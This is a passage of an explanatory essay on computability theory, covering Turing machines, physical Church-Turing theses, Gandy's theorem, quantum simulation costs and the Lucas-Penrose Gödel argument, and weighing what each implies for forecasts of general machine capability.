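# What limits on computing physical systems imply for forecasts of general machine capability

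## What it means for a physical system to be computable

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics and logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It dates from the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists for some precisely stated problems. From the 1960s on, a few logicians and physicists asked whether nature might contain a system that follows exact laws but whose behaviour no computer program could reproduce. The question became prominent in the mid-1980s, and nobody has settled it.

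Whether physical systems are computable matters for artificial intelligence because brains are physical systems. If a digital computer can reproduce anything physical, it can in principle reproduce whatever a brain does, and forecasting general machine capability (a machine's ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do, at their level or above) is a matter of estimating how hard the engineering is. If instead some physical processes are beyond any program, and human thought depends on them, a forecast that gives a date for such machines could be wrong no matter how much hardware is added. Several authors have argued for something like this second view, but they and their opponents often mean different things by "cannot be computed", so the term needs to be defined carefully.

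### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 a "computer" was a person, usually a clerk who did arithmetic by fixed rules. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes what such a person can do in terms of a simple imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list, and a head that sits over one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal states, which stand in for the clerk's states of mind. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table of instructions specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

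Turing's first example of a computing machine prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, and it needs only four states. It prints a 0 and steps right, steps right again, prints a 1 and steps right, steps right again, and returns to its first state. It leaves gaps because longer calculations need space for rough notes. Nobody has found a sensible way to make this kind of machine more powerful. The philosopher Ord notes in *Hypercomputation* that machines with several tapes, or with the ability to branch, still compute exactly the same functions. Turing also showed how to build one universal machine that takes a description of any other machine as its input and does what that machine would do. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite.

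There are problems that no machine of this kind can solve. The most famous is the halting problem, which is determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program would stop on that input. If such a program, H, existed, we could use it to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D loops for ever. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

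No single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, although anyone can confirm that a particular program stops by running it until it does. Logicians call a family of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. Several undecidability results in physics work by building a Turing machine out of a physical system, at least on paper, so that a question about the system's future becomes a question about whether the machine stops.

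### Computing a continuous quantity

A Turing machine handles separate symbols, whereas physicists describe positions and voltages with real numbers, whose digits may never end. Turing dealt with this by calling a number computable if a machine can write down its digits one after another. All fractions are computable, and so are π and e. The digits of π never end, but anyone who wants the first thousand can run a program until it has printed them.

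Most real numbers are not computable. The possible programs can be numbered, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out, there are too few programs to compute every real number. Ord describes an uncomputable number based on a list of every pairing of a program with an input. Its nth binary digit is 1 if the nth pairing halts and 0 if it does not. A program that printed those digits would solve the halting problem.

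A program can still approximate this number. It starts with every digit at 0, runs all the pairings side by side, and changes a digit to 1 whenever the corresponding run stops. The estimates approach the right value, but no program can work out how far off the current estimate is. The modern definition therefore also requires a computable bound on the error. Roughly as Copeland and Shagrir put it in *Physical Computability Theses*, a number r is computable if one program produces fractions that approach r and another program, d, gives for each m a position d(m) such that from the d(m)th fraction onwards the error is always below 1/2^m.

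Functions of real numbers work the same way. The program receives the input to some accuracy, returns the output to whatever accuracy the user wants, and has to be able to work out how good the input must be for that. Addition is the easy case. To get x + y to within a thousandth, it is enough to know x and y each to within half a thousandth. (The full definition that Copeland and Shagrir adopt, from the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk, also requires that a computable sequence of inputs yield a computable sequence of outputs.)

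This answers one quick argument that physics is noncomputable, a version of which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini put forward. If physical quantities vary continuously, the argument goes, nearly all of them have noncomputable values, so a rolling ball turns one noncomputable number into another, which no Turing machine can do. Copeland and Shagrir reply that addition also turns noncomputable numbers into noncomputable numbers, yet it is computable because a program can get as close to the answer as anyone likes. That seems right, and it means that the failures that matter for the rest of the debate are those where approximation fails. Copeland and Shagrir add that the known laws of physics mostly pass this test, and that the best-known exception is a peculiar solution of the wave equation.

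### A thesis about clerks and theses about physics

The Church-Turing thesis, in its original form, is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute by following a mechanical method. Such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps, and a person can carry it out with only paper and pencil and without any insight. Logicians have good reason to accept the thesis, because several very different definitions of mechanical calculation turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and attempts to find a counterexample have failed.

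The original Church-Turing thesis does not settle what a physical system can do. If somebody built a device that used an exotic physical effect to answer halting questions, the thesis would still stand, because it is about what a clerk can compute by following rules. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, object that the name now covers many claims that neither Church nor Turing made. This confusion has affected the philosophy of mind. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the most prominent arguments that use the thesis to conclude that the mind is a kind of computer, and found them unsound.

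To get from mathematics to brains one needs a physical Church-Turing thesis, which is an empirical claim about the world. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed one in 1985, and others have followed. Copeland and Shagrir sort them into three strengths:

- The modest thesis: "Every function computed by any physical computing system is Turing computable."
- The bold thesis, which drops the restriction to computing systems: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system "to any specified degree of accuracy".
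- The super-bold thesis: "Every physical aspect of the behavior of any physical system is Turing computable", including the answers to yes-or-no questions about it.

The super-bold thesis entails the bold one, which entails the modest one, so a counterexample to the modest thesis would refute all three.

The difference between the bold and super-bold theses matters for the argument about machines. A program may be able to give the position of every planet in the solar system on any date to any accuracy, yet there may be no general method for answering questions such as "Is the solar system stable?", which concern all future dates at once. Similarly, each step of a Turing machine is computable, but no general method can determine whether any given machine will ever halt. So even if the super-bold thesis is false, a computer could still simulate every physical system to any accuracy for any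 finite time. Since a brain works for about a century at most, someone who thinks brains can do more than digital machines must show that the bold thesis is false. A proof that some question about the unlimited future is undecidable does not show this.

Copeland and Shagrir are cautious about whether any of the three theses is true. In 2019 they knew of "not a shred of evidence" that the super-bold thesis fails in the actual universe, but they thought it premature to assert the thesis. Any evidence against the weaker theses would also count against the super-bold one, so they knew of none against those either.

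### Usable computations and fast ones

Piccinini (2011) thinks the bold thesis is the wrong thing to argue about, because strange processes that nobody could use are enough to falsify it. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* proposes instead that a process should count only if it is "usable by a finite observer to obtain the desired values of a function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* breaks this requirement into six conditions. An observer must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error. A rule that can be stated without mentioning the process must link outputs to inputs. The process must be repeatable, and the user must be able to set it to the input of interest. It must be possible to build the system, and the system must not break down before it finishes.

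Ord illustrates what the requirement excludes with a thought experiment about a mineral rod whose length is a noncomputable number, in a world where arbitrarily fine measurement is possible. Measuring the rod produces digits that no program could produce. But if nobody knows which noncomputable number it is, the digits can't be used to answer a mathematical question, so the rod is useless as a computer. Ord then supposes that the best scientific theory implies that all rods of this mineral have the same length, so that measuring one tells you the lengths of the others. In that case, Ord would say that people can harness the process physically but not mathematically.

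That middle case matters because Piccinini's requirement may be stricter than a sceptic about machine intelligence needs. A brain could conceivably benefit from a noncomputable process even if no scientist could ever say what function the process computed. But the process would still have to be repeatable and reliable, because a brain that got a different answer each time it faced the same problem would gain nothing from the answers being noncomputable.

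Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute, and people have proposed many designs for it. One imaginary machine performs each step in half the time of the step before, so it completes infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first. That is enough to determine whether any given Turing machine halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be both buildable and reliable, and that the modest thesis remains plausible.

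Whether a system is computable is a separate question from how long the computation takes. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can efficiently simulate any reasonable model of computation. "Efficiently" means that the simulation's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the original running time. The thesis may well be false. Peter Shor's method for finding the prime factors of a number on a quantum computer is much faster than the best known method for ordinary machines, although some computer scientists dispute that the quantum computer it assumes is physically reasonable. Even so, a standard quantum computer can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

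Recent writing about AI still confuses computability with efficient computability. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025), for instance, defines a single "Extended or Physical Church–Turing thesis", on which a digital computer can efficiently simulate every physical process. Quantum speed-ups aren't evidence that physics is noncomputable, and the computability of physics doesn't imply that simulating a brain would be practical, but anyone who adopts that definition will be tempted to draw either conclusion.

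### Noncomputable, intractable, chaotic, unmodelled

Four different obstacles can prevent a computer from computing a physical system, and arguments about the limits of machines tend to switch from one to another.

A problem is noncomputable if no program solves it, however long it runs. For example, if there is no cap on the memory an app can use, no automatic check can correctly determine for every app whether it will ever hang, even with faster chips.

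A problem is intractable if a program could solve it, but the time or memory required grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets larger. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether all the conditions in a long contract could hold at once, and the conditions depend on many separate yes-or-no facts. Checking every combination of facts (the truth-table method) always works, but ten facts give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods solve many such cases quickly, but no one knows whether any method can solve all of them quickly. This is the P versus NP question.

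Predicting a chaotic system depends on measuring its starting state very precisely, because small differences in that state grow exponentially. This is why weather forecasts become unreliable after a week or two. If an error doubles every second, measuring the starting state to one more decimal place extends the prediction by only a little over three seconds. Duwell's *Physics and Computation* cites a 1992 experiment in which Shinbrot and colleagues carefully tried to release two matching double pendulums (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) in the same way, but the pendulums' motions diverged very quickly. Duwell regards systems like this as devastating to the idea that Turing machines can simulate everything.

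Whether a physical system counts as computable depends on what the simulation is for. If the aim is to predict what one particular pendulum will do, as it is for Duwell, the conclusion that the pendulum is not computable is hard to resist. Duwell considers the obvious reply that the measurement is at fault, not the Turing machine, but thinks it greatly weakens the thesis that physical systems are computable. For machine capability, however, the weaker thesis looks like the relevant one. In the experiment, neither pendulum's motion predicted the other's, though both were working double pendulums. Likewise, a machine does not have to reproduce a specific person's next thought to think as well as a person.

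Finally, a system may be unmodelled, meaning that nobody has equations for it that a computer could use. The usual example is ordinary conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general machine capability is impossible because people and their surroundings are systems of this kind. They call this "a claim about the availability of models" and say it has nothing to do with computing speed. They do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Theorems about noncomputable physics therefore neither support nor weaken their argument, and showing that the brain is computable in principle would not be enough to refute it.

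Only noncomputability comes with a proof that no program will ever compute the system's behavior. Better algorithms and approximate answers can help with intractability, better instruments and shorter forecasts can help with chaos, and a system that lacks a model this year may have one later. Landgrebe and Smith deny that minds could be modeled later, but they have to argue for this on grounds other than computability.

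### Why randomness does no harm

Physics very probably does contain one kind of noncomputable behaviour, which is randomness. A detector next to a radioactive sample could record a 1 for each second in which any atom decays and a 0 for each second in which none does. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the outcome is truly random. There are only as many computable sequences as there are programs, and infinite sequences outnumber them so heavily that the chance of the detector producing a computable one is zero. If such a process could continue forever, the bold thesis would be false, as Copeland and Shagrir accept.

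If physical randomness made some systems noncomputable, this would give brains no advantage over digital computers. A computer connected to a detector or another source of physical noise can produce noncomputable sequences of the same kind. It will not reproduce the exact sequence that another detector recorded, but neither would a second sample of the same material. We only ever have finite records, and any finite record is computable because a program can contain the whole list.

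Nor can anyone use the noise to compute something new. A random process fails Piccinini's conditions badly: nobody can choose its input, repeat its output, or state in advance the rule it follows. The mathematics agrees. Suppose a machine that tosses fair coins gives the correct value of some function more than half the time on every input. An ordinary program can compute the same function by working through the possible runs of tosses, longer and longer ones, until a single answer accounts for more than half of the probability. Coins can save time, but they do not extend the range of functions within reach. (Copeland and Shagrir disagree with each other about how to describe this. Copeland holds that a computer with a random element is a counterexample even to the modest thesis, and Shagrir denies that such a machine *computes* the sequence it emits. Nothing about machine capability seems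 to hang on it.)

If neurons turned out to make essential use of thermal or quantum noise, engineers could add a noise source to their machines. A sceptic needs to show behaviour that is noncomputable but also lawful enough to be useful, which is much harder than showing that neurons rely on noise.

### What a sceptic has to show

To get from noncomputable physics to a different forecast, a sceptic has to establish five things, and later sections test them:

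1. Physics contains noncomputable behaviour, of a kind that a noise source cannot match.
2. The brain uses it.
3. Some cognitive ability depends on that use.
4. No digital method reaches the same ability by another route.
5. Forecasts of general machine capability must therefore change.

Showing that the brain contains noncomputable processes would not be enough to establish a limit on general machine capability. A brain could contain such processes, much as a table has a length with endless digits, without any thinking depending on them. Even if a human ability does depend on them, a machine might achieve it differently, as chess programs came to beat grandmasters without copying how they think. A given forecast might also not concern that ability. And a limit on digital computers need not apply to other machines, since engineers could try to build the same physics into a device.

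The probabilities of the claims also multiply. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the conclusion about a 33% chance. This only illustrates the arithmetic, and a single very strong argument could support several claims at once. A sceptic who starts from intractability or missing models instead of noncomputability replaces the first claim but still has to explain why no other digital method would work.

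## The view that digital machines can match any physical system

The main opponents of such a sceptic hold that a digital computer can in principle reproduce the behaviour of any physical system, including a brain. If they are right, the first of the sceptic's five claims is false and there is no need to consider the other four. Their case rests on two principles that physicists proposed in 1985 and a 1980 theorem that shows how such principles could be true.

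### Two principles from 1985

Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that one universal machine, operating "by finite means", can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". The simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the machine from the system. This means that if both are prepared in the same way and the same quantities are measured, the results have the same probabilities. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, only a finite part of it moves in each step, and the motion follows a finite rule that depends only on the state of a finite part.

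Turing machines operate by finite means, but they cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics. A classical pendulum can start from any of a continuum of angles, which far outnumber the possible finite inputs to a Turing machine. Deutsch addressed this by replacing the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer, which he showed can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one where each measurement has finitely many possible outcomes).

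As evidence that real systems have a finite number of states, Deutsch cited a result that Jacob Bekenstein derived from the thermodynamics of black holes. A region with surface area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, G the gravitational constant and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, big enough to hold a human brain, the exponent is about 10^68.

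The bold thesis is a relaxed version of Deutsch's principle that requires only approximate simulation by an ordinary Turing machine. Many authors call both the "Church-Turing-Deutsch principle." The relaxed version is enough for the question of machine capability, since no two human brains match perfectly either.

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) argued that universal computers can simulate any physical system if every finite region contains a finite amount of information, information travels at a finite rate, and space has finitely many dimensions.

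Most of Wolfram's paper is about how much work a simulation takes. Astronomers can calculate the date of a distant eclipse without working through every day in between. For other systems, which Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, the only way to find out what they will do is to follow them step by step. Any system that can act as a universal computer is irreducible, because no computer can, in general, work out its own result faster than by running the computation. If brains are irreducible, nobody will find a quick formula for what a person will think next year. But a machine meant to think like a person only has to keep up with a brain.

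Deutsch regarded the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy, and wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, disagreed with Deutsch, arguing that no physical principle underlies the original Church-Turing thesis. If Timpson is right, the evidence for that thesis does not support Deutsch's principle.

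### Gandy's theorem

The logician Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that, under assumptions much like Wolfram's, no machine can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. His theorem covers deterministic machines built from discrete parts, with a minimum size for the parts and a maximum speed for signals. It holds even if there is no limit on how many parts change at once. *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all update at the same time. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours.

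A short proof by Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, shows what each assumption contributes:

1. Cut space into equal cubes. If a finite region holds finite information, each cube has finitely many possible states.
2. If signals have a maximum speed, the state of a cube a moment later depends only on that cube and the ones near it.
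3. If the laws are the same at all places and times, a single finite table gives the next state of every cube at every step.
4. If all but finitely many cubes start in a blank resting state, and blank regions stay blank until something reaches them, a program can store the cubes that are not blank, look up what each one does next, and repeat.

Arrighi and Dowek also show that dropping any one assumption allows noncomputable behaviour. If the laws could vary from place to place, cube number n might flip its contents if and only if the nth program halts. Anyone could then find out whether program 5,000 halts by setting cube 5,000 to 0, waiting one step and looking. If one cube could hold any whole number, however large, a single step could apply a noncomputable function to it. A sceptic could therefore look for noncomputable physics in places where one of the assumptions might fail.

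Gandy excluded analog systems from the theorem, as well as Newtonian machines with rigid rods of any length or messengers of unlimited speed. Copeland and colleagues argue that the theorem also does not directly cover random processes or machines whose parts share no common clock. Nor does it cover one deterministic design that respects the speed of light, in which a computer runs forever and an observer travels into a rotating black hole. The observer experiences only a finite time but ends up with the computer's entire endless run in their past. Their final state then depends on infinitely many earlier stages with no last one, so there is no immediately preceding state to look up in the table.

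Brains are very different from rotating black holes, but Gandy's theorem alone does not show that brains are computable, because their voltages and chemical concentrations seem to vary continuously and no central clock synchronizes their cells.

### What quantum mechanics adds

Quantum mechanics, taken literally, violates Gandy's assumption about finite information. The state of a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers (amplitudes) with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A qubit can be in any of a continuum of such states, but measuring it gives only 0 or 1. Arrighi and Dowek therefore require only that each finite region have a finite-dimensional state space, with amplitudes from a restricted set of computable numbers. They also require the whole system to evolve by unitary operations, the reversible operations that quantum theory prescribes for isolated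 systems. With these changes, they prove a quantum version of Gandy's theorem.

The restrictions matter because the textbook theory allows any unitary operation. Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that one such operation takes the number of a program and a single bit, and flips the bit if and only if the program halts. His example doesn't show how to build a device that does this, but it does mean that quantum theory alone doesn't guarantee computability. Arrighi and Dowek also wonder whether their assumptions fit modern physics, since it may be impossible to divide space into such pieces without favouring some directions over others.

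Deutsch showed that quantum computers compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing machines. The state of N qubits is a list of 2^N amplitudes, and each operation multiplies the list by a matrix, which a person with enough time could do with pen and paper.

A digital machine can need a great deal of memory to simulate a quantum system exactly. According to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), an exact simulation of N qubits in single precision takes 2^(N+3) bytes. For 48 qubits that is about 2.25 million gigabytes, spread over 16,384 chips, and every extra qubit doubles it. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) reports a 50-qubit simulation made possible by storing each amplitude in 2 bytes instead of 16. At 100 qubits, single precision would take about 10^31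 bytes.

These computing requirements are for simulating arbitrary quantum computations, and some particular problems can be simulated with more efficient methods. The requirements would apply to brains only if thinking depended on large, delicate quantum states that no more efficient method could handle. Even then, simulating a brain would be computable, though intractable on ordinary hardware, and engineers could try a quantum computer, which can hold a 48-qubit state using only 48 qubits.

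### From physics to brains

The argument for machines then has four steps:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes from moment to moment.
3. A computer can simulate any change of that kind, to whatever accuracy we choose.
4. So no ability of the brain is in principle beyond a computer.

Many critics of machine intelligence accept the first two steps. Landgrebe and Smith, for instance, call themselves strict materialists.

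Getting from the third step to the fourth also assumes that simulating an ability amounts to having it. This is false of many things, since a simulated storm produces no actual rain, but it is much more plausible for cognitive tasks. If a simulated mathematician produces a proof, other mathematicians can check it and use it like any other proof. A forecast of what machines can do does not depend on whether the simulated mathematician would be conscious.

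The third step is the weak one. It relies on the bold thesis, which is still unproven according to Copeland and Shagrir and, more recently, Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*

However, the argument requires only that one kind of warm, wet object, the brain, can be simulated for about a century. It doesn't require simulating black holes or specially prepared waves. Someone could reasonably be unsure whether the thesis holds for every physical system and still think the third step very likely holds for brains. That view assumes that brains rely on ordinary, computable physics, which could be wrong.

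### What neural networks can represent

Some defenders of machine intelligence appeal to neural networks instead of physics. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the first versions of what is now called the universal approximation theorem. In the general form that Landgrebe and Smith give, it starts from a continuous function σ, from real numbers to real numbers, that is not a polynomial. Take any continuous function f that turns n numbers into m numbers, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any error ε > 0. Then there are a whole number k, matrices A and C, and a vector b of length k such that

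g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in K. Here g is a network with one hidden layer of k units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies σ, and the outputs are weighted sums of the results.

So if a skill amounts to a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it to any accuracy short of perfection, but the theorem does not show how to find that network. For example, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, some network would return the winning lottery numbers when given the date of any draw next year. No one can train that network yet because the training data do not exist. This form of the theorem also sets no limit on k, so the network might be too big to build.

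Landgrebe and Smith also make the point about training, and add two more. The theorem covers only a bounded set of inputs, whereas the situations that arise in the world are open-ended and changing. It also assumes a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that human behaviour follows one. A fairly good reply to this last objection is that, although people respond differently to the same question on different days, we can count the state of the brain as part of the input. If physical laws do not change, the function from the present state and incoming signals to the next state does not change either (apart from any randomness). This does not resolve the more serious difficulty about training.

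Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has made a much stronger claim that does cover learning. In a Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) conjectured that any pattern in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". The lecture's main example was AlphaFold, a system that learned from known examples to predict the shapes of proteins. In an interview that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published in 2026, Hassabis said more cautiously that the conjecture may hold for most natural systems. His reason was that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, so there should be a pattern for a network to learn.

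If the conjecture is true, it would matter far more to a forecaster than the approximation theorem does. But AlphaFold is one success, in a field with many solved examples. The conjecture also can't extend to everything that follows a simple rule. A good cipher follows such a rule, but cryptographers design ciphers so that no efficient method can recover the rule from the output.

### Whether anyone needs the equations

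In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith raised a different objection to the argument from physics. Simulating a brain requires its equations and its starting state. In quantum mechanics, these are the Hamiltonian, the expression for the system's energy that determines how it evolves, and the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. The model must also include the surroundings, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody ever will.

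They are surely right that nobody can do this today, and a scan of every particle in a living brain may never be feasible. But the argument concludes that a suitable program exists, which can be true even if nobody can write it down. In chess, for example, mathematicians can prove that either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw, so perfect play exists, although no one knows what it looks like. Landgrebe and Smith accept something close to this when they write that simulability in principle is compatible with their view, which concerns the models people can obtain.

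The figure of 10^26 particles may also exaggerate what a builder would need. General machine capability requires only a starting state that works, and there must be a vast number of those. Every healthy newborn has one that nobody had to specify. A much coarser description might also be enough, because people go on thinking while their molecules move around and are replaced, but nobody has yet shown which description would work.

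Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events, and so would not predict an open environment. This objection seems weaker, because people do not have a predictive model of an open environment either. They respond to events as they happen, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the brain's capacity to respond adequately to such events without preparation. A faithful simulation that received the same sights and sounds as the brain would respond in the same way.

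### Simulating a brain without calling it a computer

The argument doesn't depend on the idea that the brain is a computer, though people often think it does. This helps the argument, because that idea is hard to define precisely. Wolpert and Korbel point out that one physical system can carry out many different computations, depending on how an observer translates its physical states into symbols. For example, an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if high stands for 0. A chip's designers choose the translation in advance, but nobody chose one for the brain, so it has no single answer to which computation it performs.

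Wolpert and Korbel define what it takes for a physical system to emulate a computation. If the system starts in a state that represents any given state of the computation, then after evolving for a while it must be in a state that represents whatever the computation would have reached by then. They also require that the translation between physical and computational states be easy to work out, since otherwise the person translating could be doing all the computing.

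In a brain simulation, the computer is the physical system, it emulates the brain's changing state, and the engineers choose the translation. This does not require the brain to process symbols, just as meteorologists can simulate hurricanes without supposing that hurricanes compute. Piccinini's criticism of attempts to derive a computational theory of mind from the Church-Turing thesis therefore does not apply to this argument, and someone who thinks that the brain is nothing like a computer can still accept all four steps.

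### What a forecaster can take from it

A forecaster who is 95% confident that brains can be simulated can assign at most 5% probability to machines never matching people because brains do something noncomputable. The figure should probably be lower, since machines might reach the same abilities in another way. The other 95% could go to any date, or to "never" for some other reason, such as cost or the lack of a model of the brain.

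The argument can't be used to estimate how much computation simulating a brain would take, because it applies equally to a simulation of 10^26 particles and to one of whole cells, which would take far less. Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on that choice. The argument also doesn't show how to build such machines with current methods, because it is about copying a brain, whereas the leading AI companies train networks on data. Deutsch and Wolfram published their principles in 1985, and the argument from them was as good then as it is now, so it can't be a reason to expect such machines in one decade rather than another.

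## The view that human thought depends on noncomputable physics

The case for simulating brains depends on the assumption that they run on ordinary, computable physics. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects this assumption. He argues that mathematicians can do something no program can do and that, since mathematicians are made of matter, some physical law must be noncomputable. The claim about mathematicians comes from the philosopher John Lucas. Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and added the conclusion about physics.

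### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove by arithmetic that this proof exists. That would prove the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). This is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

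Penrose prefers a version due to Turing, which is closer to the halting problem. Let A be a program for showing that other programs run forever. Its inputs are the number of a program, q, and an input for that program, n. If A stops, this certifies that program q never stops on input n. Suppose A is sound, meaning that its certificates are always right. When q and n are the same, A's computation depends on a single number, so it appears in the list of all programs, say as program k. Running A on k and k is then the same computation as running program k on input k. If that computation stopped, A would have certified that it never stops, so it must run forever. We can therefore conclude that program k never stops on input k, although A never certifies this.

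Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine is an adequate model of a mind:

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
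3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person is not that machine, and the same reasoning works for any other machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms produces a different machine, which has a Gödel sentence of its own. An engineer could also program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever. Lucas replied that a finite rule must generate this endless list, so the improved machine still corresponds to a formal system and still has a Gödel sentence. He compared the dispute to a game in which someone who believes minds are mechanical first specifies a machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

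Turing had already objected in 1950 that such a victory is over one machine at a time, and that some other machine could always do better. Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was asking whether any single machine could do everything a mind does, not whether minds are superior to machines. He expected machines to outdo people in most respects.

Lucas also wrote that a sufficiently complex artefact might one day become unpredictable and "begin to have a mind of its own". He would then say that its builders had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in the sense of his argument. Lucas was therefore not setting a limit on everything people might build, which matters for forecasts, but his argument still covers digital computers because they follow a program however complex they become.

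### Whether we can know that our own system is consistent

Most critics reject the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. A machine can prove this conditional statement too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they should be unable to prove theirs.

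The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas's paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Lucas answered that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof inside the system. He said people can still argue informally for their own consistency from outside the system, and must assume it to think at all. The encyclopedia's reply, which seems right, is that having to assume we are consistent doesn't make us consistent. Lucas himself mentioned the awkward precedent of naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking until logicians found a contradiction in it.

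Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. Constructing a Gödel sentence for a system requires understanding the system's program in detail. The program that captures a person's mathematical ability, if there is one, might be too complex for anyone to understand that well. Gödel's theorem would then show only that either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or one does and people cannot comprehend its axioms. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help construct the sentence. Lucas (2003) added that if we are machines but know nothing about which machine we are, the claim that we are machines loses all content.

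This last reply is not convincing. The claim that people have genomes was meaningful before anyone had sequenced one. In the same way, "some program does what a mathematician's brain does" is a definite claim about the world, even if nobody ever identifies the program. Help from colleagues and computers may not be enough either. They could mechanically write down the sentence for a given program. But to know that the sentence is true, they would have to know that the program is consistent, and they would not learn that from a printout of a billion lines.

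C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people have a similar weakness. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone else can say so. Penrose dislikes such examples because they resemble the paradoxical "This sentence is false", whereas a Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement of arithmetic. His objection is fair, but the example still illustrates how a reasoner can miss a truth that is obvious to others without being less intelligent than they are.

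### Reasoners who make mistakes

Gödel's theorem does not limit an inconsistent machine, which can prove its own Gödel sentence because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Everyone makes mistakes, including mathematicians, and Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because we withdraw a contradiction when we notice it and are not willing to assert just anything. He concluded that people resemble a consistent machine that occasionally malfunctions, and that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

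Decades later, Putnam (1995) gave a better version of the objection in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*. He accepted that mathematicians correct their errors on reflection. But a program that simulates them would then have to be able to revise its earlier conclusions, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

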